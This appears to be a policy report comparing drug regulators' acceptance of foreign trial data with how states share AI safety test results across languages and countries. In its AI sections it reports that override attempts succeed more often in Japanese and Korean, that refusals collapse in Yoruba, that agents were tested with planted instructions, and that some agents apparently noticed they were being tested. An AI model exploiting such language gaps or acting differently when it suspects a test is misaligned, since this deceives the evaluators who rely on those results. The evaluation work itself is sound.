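The FDA's *Considerations for Generating Clinical Evidence from Oncology Multiregional Clinical Development Programs* (September 2024) recommends that trials for cancers common in the United States, such as breast and colorectal cancer, enroll equal numbers of patients from each major geographical region in the trial, including North America. For cancers much rarer in the United States than elsewhere, it recommends enrolling patients in proportion to each region's size and how common the disease is there. A trial can still draw heavily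 on one foreign region if the company runs at least one other pivotal trial that represents American patients.

Equal allocation would be a large change for many trials. DAPA-HF, the trial that supported dapagliflozin's use in heart failure, had 14% of its patients in North America, whereas equal numbers from its four regions would have required 25%.

The FDA also wants the control group to receive the American standard of care where possible. If doctors abroad use a different treatment, the trial can let them choose among several, but enough patients must receive the American one to allow a good comparison. The agency concedes that a single trial may not be able to meet every regulator's requirements, in which case a company may need separate trials.

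The recommendations aren't binding, and in April 2026 the FDA still listed the document as a draft, not for implementation. Companies planning a trial may follow the recommendations anyway, because a refusal after several years of work costs far more than recruiting extra patients at the start.

### China, South Korea and Taiwan

China now accepts foreign evidence much more readily than it used to. It joined ICH in 2017, began accepting data from multiregional trials and set criteria for using trials run abroad. Between 2018 and 2020 it published lists of urgently needed foreign drugs that were eligible for faster approval.

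Tang and Yang (2026), in *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China*, counted 82 foreign drugs that China approved from 2010 to 2017 and 279 from 2018 to 2025. The median delay after American approval fell from 3.9 years to 3.3. They sorted the later drugs by the evidence from Chinese patients:

| Evidence from Chinese patients | Drugs | Median delay after US approval |
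|---|---|---|
| None required | 94 | 2.9 years |
| Multiregional trial that included China | 103 | 2.0 years |
| Bridging study | 23 | 3.5 years |
| Additional Chinese trials | 59 | 5.7 years |

The delay figures cover only drugs that also had American approval. They don't show how much time each kind of study adds, because the groups of drugs also differed in other ways. More than half of the drugs with no Chinese trial were for rare diseases, and many had been on sale abroad for years before China offered them an exemption. That would explain why they arrived later than drugs from multiregional trials, even though they needed less local evidence. Companies that included China in a multiregional trial had probably planned to sell there from the start.

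Even so, the 59 drugs with additional Chinese trials took so much longer that the trials probably caused part of the delay. The Chinese regulator's median review took 427 days in the later period, so most of the delay came before the company applied.

Skerritt and colleagues write that China requires a bridging study in local patients for medicines already proven abroad, except for conditional approvals for some life-threatening diseases. In Tang and Yang's figures, a third of the drugs needed no Chinese trial, which suggests that practice is more flexible. But the exemptions went mainly to drugs for rare diseases and urgently needed drugs, and none went to a drug still unapproved abroad when the company applied in China. A company that wants to launch a new drug in China and the United States at the same time therefore still has good reason to enrol Chinese patients.

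Taiwan has published standards for bridging studies with local participants, most recently in 2023, and South Korea issued a guideline on bridging data in 2025. According to Skerritt and colleagues, written rules such as South Korea's don't usually specify a number of local patients, but regulators often tell companies what number they expect. When a company hears the number only in a meeting, outsiders can't check it against ICH's advice that such minimums need a scientific reason, so the expectation is hard to study or challenge.

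### Does a local quota answer the regulator's question?

In their May 2026 review, Skerritt and colleagues argue that there is rarely a scientific reason to require trials to enrol patients from a particular country. They would make multiregional trials the default and require local patients only where early studies or similar drugs give a strong reason to expect a difference. Skerritt's two co-authors, Chan and Chakravarty, work for Eli Lilly, which abandoned sintilimab in the United States. Their employer is relevant because drug companies save money when regulators drop local requirements, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

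Most of the evidence in the review is about biology, where important ethnic differences are uncommon and differences between individuals usually matter more. Much of the FDA's case is about medical practice, which this evidence hardly addresses. Suppose that in a country with no further treatment once a certain cancer worsens, patients live for 12 months on chemotherapy alone and 18 months if they also take a new drug. In the United States, patients in the control group might switch to a similar drug when their cancer worsens and live for 16 months. If those on the new drug still lived for 18 months, its advantage would shrink from six months to two, even though the drug acted identically in both countries.

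Skerritt and colleagues accept that differences in medical practice can affect results, and they recommend using the same comparison drugs and enrollment criteria in every country. The FDA also wants a suitable control group, so the two sides agree on much of the remedy, but they still disagree about whether a trial also needs a certain number of Americans. It may need some for practical reasons if hospitals abroad can't provide the treatments that American patients would receive later.

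The FDA also points out that the American share of patients in multiregional cancer trials has been falling, which makes it harder to check whether Americans respond like other patients. Equal allocation would only partly solve this problem. Suppose a trial has 90% power overall, and the drug has the planned effect in other patients but none in Americans. If 5% of the patients are American, an interaction test has about an 11% chance of detecting the difference. If a third are American, the chance is still only 33%.

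The FDA also argues that early studies are too small to rule out regional differences, so it won't accept their failure to find one as a reason to run the main trial in a single foreign country. This argument is right for efficacy and most side effects, but less convincing for blood levels of a drug, which a couple of dozen volunteers can be enough to compare.

Ticagrelor supports the FDA's side. Few patients outside the United States took the high aspirin doses that may explain its poor American result, so a trial without Americans would have had almost no chance of finding the problem. No one had predicted it, so a rule that required local patients only where there was already a strong reason to expect a difference might not have required any Americans. Metoprolol supports the other side, because its poor American result was probably due to chance. A regulator often can't tell from the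 trial alone whether a different result in local patients is real or a false alarm.

Quotas also conflict. If a trial divides its patients equally among North America, Europe and Asia, Asia gets a third. Japan's stricter method requires about 20% of a trial with a few hundred patients, and companies sometimes reserve 10–20% for China. Together these take up 30–40% of the trial, which leaves little or no room in Asia's third for South Korea and Taiwan. Participants in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's discussion, which Lilly and three other drug companies funded, also warned about competing targets. The participants, who included drug companies and trial hospitals, suggested choosing patients to reflect the factors that might change a drug's effect, and sometimes checking for differences after approval.

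That approach would work well for factors that investigators already know about, such as a tumour mutation. It would have helped less with ticagrelor, because nobody knew beforehand that aspirin dose might matter. Including a modest number of patients from each large region is a reasonable precaution against such surprises. Requiring a fixed number from every country, or a separate trial after a good multiregional one, is much harder to defend.

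### Attracting trials

Regulators may want local trials for reasons unrelated to evidence. Trials bring hospitals money, doctors experience and patients early access to new drugs. Skerritt and colleagues suggest that requiring local trials could be a formal or informal way to encourage more of them. They don't show that any particular regulator has acted for this reason, and they note that countries seeking more trials usually offer incentives instead. Australia, for example, attracts companies with tax benefits and quick permission to start trials.

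In its 2023 notice, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare still encourages companies to include Japan from phase I, partly to improve the country's ability to discover and develop drugs. The government has also set a target for the number of new multiregional trials. But the ministry no longer generally requires early participation. In 1985, the FDA similarly refused to treat American jobs and science as a reason to require American trials.

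One way to check a regulator's motive is to ask whether a company could meet the demand abroad. If the concern is about genes or body size, volunteers of the right ancestry living in another country should be acceptable. Japan's old phase I requirement passes this test because companies could run the study outside Japan. If the concern is about medical practice, the trial may have to take place in local hospitals, so a demand for local sites is weak evidence of motive. Unwritten quotas are the hardest to judge because the regulator doesn't have to publish a reason for them.

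## Whether AI safety results change with language and country

Under E5, a regulator asks which properties of a drug could make its effect differ between populations. The equivalent question for an AI evaluation is which results change when users speak another language, another country's law applies, or another laboratory runs the test.

Applying safety results across countries is in one way simpler for AI models than for drugs. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be identical in Nairobi and Tokyo, so the model has no equivalent of a gene that is common in one place and rare in another. The differences come from the users, the law and the testers, which would be extrinsic factors under E5.

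Much of the evidence comes from three joint exercises by members of a network of government AI institutes. The network covers nine countries and the European Union. It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to its British member, UK AISI (2026).

### One model in three laboratories

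Before blaming a difference on language or country, it helps to know how much results vary when neither changes. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public tests. The scores come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

| Institute | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) |
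|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's institute first scored the model 6.5 points lower in maths than the American institute did, even though both had shown it the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked out the final number. The American institute had given its score a margin of error of 0.5 points, but such margins account for chance in which questions are in the test, not for faults in the code.

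The gap in reading comprehension came from how the teams prompted the model, not from a mistake. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The American score is closer to what the model can do when an expert uses it, and the British score may be closer to what an ordinary user gets. Drug trials have a similar problem when the hospitals in a trial are better equipped than ordinary clinics.

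These tests measured ordinary skills, but many safety evaluations check whether a system can do something dangerous. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers, warns that testers can seriously misjudge a model's abilities if they don't work to bring them out. A state that saw only the result from a poor set-up could therefore underestimate the danger.

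*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's third exercise, part of which was about hacking. The British, Australian and European Union institutes gave two open models 119 security puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The choice of puzzles affected the results most, while some settings made little difference. Changing the instructions or taking away one of the models' tools had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly helped. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made one model worse and left the other unaffected.

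Single attempts were unreliable, though. In the easier set of 79, one model solved each of 45 puzzles in some attempts but not in others. Two laboratories that each tried every puzzle once could easily disagree about which ones the model can solve. They would disagree less about the overall score, which would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points even if the model had a 50% chance of solving each of those 45 puzzles.

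The model itself can also differ between laboratories. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed the weights to save memory. Its guide recommends recording the provider, comparing early results with the developer's published scores, investigating any large discrepancy, and stating whether the model's safeguards were on. Without these steps, two reports that name the same model may be about different products, much as two tablets with the same active ingredient can release it at different rates.

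### Two chatbots in ten languages

The second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested safety directly. Institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open models that are now old. The full test had 699 English prompts, and the institutes translated all or some of them into each of nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. People at the institutes who knew the languages judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and did not help anyone cause harm.

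On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and all came within about 10–15% of it. The institutes' separate accounts of their languages show where the differences lay:

| Language | Comparison with English |
|---|---|
| Japanese | Attempts to override instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time against 26.3% for one model, and 33% against 23% for the other |
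| Korean | 98 such attempts succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| French | 8–10 points worse on such attempts, 6–8 points better on private information, about 1 point apart overall |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not |
| Cantonese | No significant difference |

The Korean result is very unlikely to be chance. If the two languages were equally safe, a split of 98 to 29 would be about six standard deviations from an even split. The small differences in Farsi and Cantonese are less reassuring than they look, because the Canadian institute translated only part of the test into those languages and left out the attempts to override instructions. That category had the weakest safeguards overall and was the one where French, Japanese and Korean did worse than English.

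The overall gap between English and French was 1 point because results in French were better than in English on private information but worse on resistance to manipulation. A state that saw only the overall gap might mistakenly conclude that the English results apply to French speakers without adjustment. A state worried mainly about manipulation would need the separate figures.

Models were sometimes safer in other languages than in English. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. These gaps are exaggerated because they compare English with the best of nine languages. With 148 privacy prompts, the best of nine equally safe languages would beat English by roughly 4 or 5 points through luck alone. Some of the individual differences are also tiny. On one set of 48 questions about private and sensitive information,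 a model scored 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

A prompt in one language often got an answer in another. One model replied in English to half of the Cantonese prompts and to more than three quarters of the Telugu ones. In one of the Japanese tests, 62% of the answers were in English. These results still matter to speakers of those languages, because they would get a similar mix of answers, but they don't show how safe a model would be if it reliably answered in their own language.

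Some answers were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the question. Graders found Telugu answers so hard to read that they could be marked safe even though the model had not refused. These results are a poor basis for extrapolation because a later version with better Telugu might understand the same request and help with it.

### When the law is different

The same answer can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, even if both use the same language. French, for example, is an official language in 27 countries.

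The Canadian institute came across this problem in Cantonese. It had translated the prompts into the Hong Kong dialect but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt used T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to test whether a model respects copyright. The copyright in Eliot's work expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything there. A bridging study would not help in such a case, because the requirement changes and the model's behaviour does not, as when two drug regulators define a disease differently.

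Translation can also change the meaning of a test prompt. One English prompt used the word "forge" about someone's handwriting, while the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". A model that refused the English prompt and helped with the Malay one might have been equally careful both times. The Canadian team noticed a related problem in Farsi, where refusals were often indirect, perhaps because a blunt one would seem rude. A model asked about denying girls an education firmly condemned the idea in English but only gently disagreed in Farsi. Both answers were acceptable under the shared guidelines, although the grader thought the Farsi one could reinforce a harmful belief.

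Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. But the more testers adapt a prompt, the harder it is to tell whether a different result comes from the model or from the new wording. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem with symptom scores. A sensible compromise would be to use literally translated prompts to compare countries and a local set to test for the risks that matter most in each one.

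The exercise was not designed to separate language from country. One way to do that would be to have graders in France, Canada and Senegal grade the same French answers.

### Larger gaps in some African languages

Languages with little text online may have bigger gaps than those the network found. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares six models, several of them old, in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most models refused far fewer harmful requests in Yoruba or Pidgin than in English. One model's refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and three models refused none of the requests in Yoruba.

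A model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer, so a refusal rate does not measure harm. Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba prompts, the lowest rate of the six models, but its answers showed little comprehension of the prompts. The study's human graders found this because they scored comprehension separately. If they had recorded only whether an answer was harmful, they would have ranked the model as the safest in Yoruba.

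*AfriGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages and compares each with English translations of the same prompts. With a standard automated grader, models appeared to refuse few unsafe requests in most of the African languages and more in English. Amharic and Swahili were partial exceptions. Refusal rates in the African languages were higher with the researchers' own grader. The researchers suggest this is partly because their grader could process longer answers without cutting them off. So part of the apparent gap came from the standard grader, but probably not all of it, since the study with human graders also found a large gap in Yoruba.

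*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) takes a simpler approach that would suit a state with few resources. It uses existing English prompts, without trying to find cleverer ones, and measures whether open models that refuse a request in English also refuse it in Somali. An automated grader sorts the answers, and a native speaker checks a sample.

The weakness also appears in finished AI applications and in languages of the Asia-Pacific region. In Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge, people from 14 countries in the region tested such applications for leaks of private data, in English and regional languages. A summary of the challenge, which appears alongside Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lists inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages among the main lessons.

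### Who grades the answers

An automated grader is usually another language model that reads each answer and applies written criteria. It is much cheaper than paying native speakers to read thousands of answers, but its accuracy also varies by language. In the second joint exercise, Vij and colleagues report how often it disagreed with the human graders:

| Language | Disagreement between human and automated graders |
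|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The French team found that people and the automated grader disagreed more often about whether an answer counted as a refusal than about whether it was acceptable. They disagreed about refusals in about 8% of cases on two of the three sets of prompts, and about acceptability in 3% of cases.

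In the Japanese-language test for which the Japanese institute published full counts, the automated grader's only errors on safety were to accept answers that people had judged unacceptable. People judged 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the grader caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. As a result, the grader rated 90% of the first model's answers acceptable, while people rated 80% acceptable. This 10-point error is about as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was looking for. If the institutes had relied on automated grading alone, the models would have looked considerably safer in Japanese than they were.

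The most common cause, across all the languages, was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The automated grader tended to accept the warning as sufficient. It also missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start. It gave different verdicts on the English and Farsi versions of a story that differed mainly in the hero's name, which was Western in one and Afghan in the other.

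Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. Several languages had only one grader. Korea had four, who often disagreed, and some of them changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Japanese team notes that its graders could see which model had produced an answer and what the automated grader had decided. This may have made them more likely to agree with the automated grader, in which case the true rate of disagreement between them and it was higher.

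Still, most of the mismatches between English and other languages were real. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of them to different answers and the rest to different graders. Graders also don't necessarily agree less in a less common language. In the Yoruba and Pidgin study, pairs of graders disagreed about harmful content in only 2.5–4.7% of cases, depending on the language, and agreed about as well in Yoruba as in English. A state that has native speakers and clear criteria can therefore measure harmful content reasonably well without a large laboratory.

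### Agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser instead of only answering questions. The rest of the network's third exercise tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless in themselves, but exposed the agent to a planted instruction or required it to identify private information in a file. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage.

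The larger of the two models behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The smaller one did so in 14% to 35%, averaging about 23%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only for the larger model, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern by language.

Chance accounts for some of the spread. If the larger model were equally safe in all nine languages, results from 156 tasks would still typically differ by about 12 points between the best and worst language. The actual difference was 24 points, so something else probably contributed. The model's safeguards could have worked less well in some languages, but translation or grading could also have affected the results. The institutes had to translate computer code as well as the tasks, and they sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent needed. In most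 cases, a different person graded each language.

The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and in some tasks it failed if it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. A language with more faulty translations would therefore get a lower safety score even if the agent did nothing dangerous.

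Grading was harder than for chatbots. One automated grader disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A state can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every foreign score, because the error changes direction between languages.

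Some agents appeared to realise they were being tested. Seah and colleagues noticed this at least twice with the larger model in English and five times with the smaller one. In one case, an agent produced a false identity and then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results may not apply to real use in any country, including the one where the test took place. Repeating a foreign test locally would not reveal this fault, because the local test would share it.

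South Korea and Singapore have since jointly tested whether AI agents could complete common multi-step tasks correctly without leaking sensitive data (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). Such routine work may vary more between countries than openly criminal requests do, because offices differ in what they treat as confidential.

### Medical questions

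Medical AI is the closest parallel to drugs, because a bad result can injure a patient and patients differ from place to place. But in medicine, a refusal can also cause harm if it leaves someone without an answer.

*HealMed* (2026) measures how often four commercial models refused to answer medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language from each model. Refusals were rare in every language. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, refused in 16 of its 3,600 answers (0.44%). Eight of those refusals were in Zulu, six were in Swahili, and two were in the other seven languages combined. GPT-5.4 refused twice, o4-mini once and Gemini 3 Flash never.

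The clustering in Zulu and Swahili is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far smaller than the gap for harmful requests in Yoruba, and it almost disappears in the newer models. The researchers note that refusals may reflect a provider's policies as well as the model's behaviour. A low refusal rate also does not show whether the answers were right, and a model that answers every question in Zulu, some of them wrongly, could do more harm than one that declines a few.

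A diagnostic system can become less useful in a new hospital even if its accuracy doesn't change, for the same reason that a drug prevents fewer strokes where strokes are rarer. Suppose a system detects 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a hospital where 100 in 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 90 of them and 90 healthy patients, so half of its alarms are correct. Where 10 in 1,000 have the disease, it flags 9 of them and 99 healthy patients, so only one alarm in twelve is correct.

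As with drugs, the second hospital needs two kinds of data. It needs to know how common the disease is among its patients, which it can often find out from its own records. It also needs to test the system locally, because the 90% figures may not hold there. For example, its scanners may produce different images, or its doctors may record symptoms differently.

### Which results have moved

Results across languages, laboratories and settings fall into three groups:

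| Changed substantially | Changed little | Not compared in the three joint exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attempts to override instructions, which was weaker in Japanese and Korean | The average acceptability of answers in French and English | Whether a model tends to deceive or pursue goals of its own |
| Refusal of harmful requests in Yoruba and Pidgin | Hacking scores, when testers changed the instructions, tools or text limit | How much a model helps a person do something dangerous |
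| Accuracy of automated graders | Refusal of medical questions by newer models | The same answers under the laws of two countries that share a language |
| Maths and reading scores, when laboratories used different code or instructions | | |

The results for AI agents are hard to classify because their scores varied a lot between languages, but faulty translations and different graders could explain much of the variation.

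The network's 2026 guide mainly covers automated tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps people, though the network may cover these later. It also leaves out how to interpret results. A tester who follows the guide should produce a result that another laboratory can reproduce, but would still need another way to decide whether the result applies in another country.

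The results of studies that measure how much a model helps people seem especially likely to change with the setting. These studies compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who have only what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. Suppose 30% of people succeed with the model in every country. If 25% succeed without it in a country with many trained biologists and good access to scientific papers, the model adds 5 percentage points. It adds 25 points in a country where only 5% succeed without it. The second country has far more reason to worry about the model, but a study from the first would not have shown this unless it reported each group's success rate separately.

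## How states share and recognise AI test results today

As of December 2026, no state appears to have a rule for when a foreign evaluation of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) can replace its own. AI has no counterpart to E5. Governments have agreed on some testing methods and occasionally test models together, but each still draws its own conclusions.

| Arrangement | What states share | Legal force |
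|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Methods, and data from joint tests | None |
| US government testing of unreleased models | Very little since the US centre stopped publishing its reports | Developers take part voluntarily |
| British government testing of unreleased models | Some data | Developers take part voluntarily |
| EU rules for the most capable models | Nothing automatically, but developers can use foreign evaluators | Binding on developers that offer models in the EU |
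| Article 39 of the EU's AI Act | Verdicts of foreign assessment bodies, where the EU has an agreement with their country | Binding once there is an agreement |
| Mappings between national standards | Methods | None |
| Manchester Compact (a British proposal) | Probably methods and information about risks | None so far |

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ran the three joint exercises, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 with a meeting in San Francisco. According to NIST, the American standards agency, members announced the findings of their first joint test at the meeting, along with a statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. In the network's *Mission statement*,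 members said they planned to work towards "technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance. They also planned to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", which leaves each member free to withhold results.

The network changed its name, dropping the word "safety", after talks in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to the government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI describes the network's aim as building "internationally recognised approaches" to evaluation. This recognition applies to methods, and members that use them don't have to accept each other's results.

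The network's main product so far is the guide to automated tests that it completed in July 2026. NAAIMES advises testers to decide what a test is for before they run it, to compare the automated grader with human graders on a sample, and to record each change to the prompts and its effect on the score. It also advises them to use the same scoring criteria whenever they compare models, but lets them adapt the prompts to find the most a model can do. Two institutes could therefore follow the guide and still report different scores for the same model, as happened with reading comprehension in the first joint exercise. The record of changes would help another government work out why.

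Deciding how much of a test to disclose is harder. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives the Canadian institute's view that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods. They should still withhold test questions about hacking or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with any tricks that got past a model's safeguards. Publishing these would help people misuse the model, and could also spoil the test, because developers might train later models on the questions. This seems right, but unless governments have a confidential way to exchange the details, they will be least able to check each other's tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

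The French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change it. This is sensible advice for one government, but following it makes the results less useful to a second government with a different decision to make.

### Access in the United States and Britain

A drug regulator can insist on more data because a company can't sell a medicine without the regulator's approval. Neither the US federal government nor the British government has this kind of power over frontier models.

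In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

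Testing a model without safeguards shows what someone could do with it after bypassing them or stealing the weights. Another country could use the result as an upper limit on the danger, but the result wouldn't show whether the version on sale refuses harmful requests. In the network's tests, refusals varied more between languages than any other behaviour.

A second American scheme covers models' hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using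 it to create a licensing requirement. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention foreign governments. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not made it public when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities, and because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on money from AI developers. Using them would add time and cost but make the results more credible at home. It would help foreign governments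 less, since they still couldn't see the test. At most they would learn whether a model had crossed a threshold, but not where the threshold was.

The United States has also become less open about its other tests. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its findings and has no permanent head. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to political interference with the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

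On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, so a foreign government has little basis for judging how far to trust an audit under the accord.

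Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but no more power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But the institute can't compel a company to share a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill.

In autumn 2026, the British institute's access to new models turned out to depend on the American government's goodwill too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports in September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share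 new models with the institute before release, but had since reversed that decision.

If the request had stood, Britain would have had to rely on American tests of those models before their release, when the American centre was no longer publishing its reports. A regulator that doubts a foreign drug trial can require the company to run another study, but the British institute could only have requested more testing.

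The two governments had already worked closely together in late 2024, when their institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the findings together. South Korea and Singapore have since jointly tested AI agents for data leaks. Joint tests like these are the closest AI equivalent of a multiregional trial. Each government sees the evidence first-hand and can investigate differences in results while both still have access to the model, but neither has to accept the other's conclusions.

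### What European law accepts

The EU's AI Act binds developers, including foreign ones that offer their models in the EU. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

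A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, much as E5 makes allowances for a drug from a familiar class. It can also skip it if it looked for evaluators early and found none who qualified. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The criteria don't include nationality, so an American or Japanese evaluator could do the work.

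NAAIMES notes that the code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result doesn't come from a fault in the method, and reproducibility means that someone else could obtain the same result. Drug regulators ask similar questions about how a trial was conducted. External validity means that the result holds under real conditions as well as in the test, which is a question of extrapolation. An American evaluation could meet all three requirements for American users and still leave doubts about whether its results apply to users in France or Poland.

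The code therefore lets developers use foreign data, but it does not bind the EU to a foreign government's conclusions. If the developer's information is insufficient, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.

Article 39 of the Act goes further, but for different products. It allows the EU to authorise assessment bodies in other countries to do the work of European ones. The EU must first have an agreement with the country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for European assessors or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. These bodies check "high-risk" AI systems, such as some biometric systems and AI in medical devices, but not frontier models. They judge systems by European rules, so a company can have the assessment done abroad but can't substitute its home country's standards. E5 similarly accepts trials from anywhere as long as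 they meet the new region's requirements.

### National schemes in Asia

China requires safety assessments of many public chatbots and similar services. Under its 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, people must check a random sample of at least 1,000 of a model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

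The human check matters because an error as large as the automated grader's in Japanese, about 10 points for one model, could make a model that clearly failed a 90% standard appear to pass. China's standard requires automated checks as well as human ones. A foreign evaluation would rarely meet the Chinese requirements anyway, which cover political content that other countries don't test for.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce the models' risks and report the results to the government. Singapore and Japan rely more on voluntary guidance, and both have worked with NIST to map their frameworks onto the American framework for managing AI risks. Singapore mapped AI Verify, its testing framework, in 2023, and Japan mapped its guidelines for businesses in 2024.

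A mapping between two frameworks lists which items in one correspond to items in the other. A company that has documented its testing for Singapore can use it to see how much of the work it could reuse in the United States. But the mapping covers the frameworks, not any particular test result. Two countries may both require a test for harmful answers and still disagree about which languages to test, the pass mark or what counts as harmful.

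### The Manchester Compact

Britain now wants a broader agreement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents;
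- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

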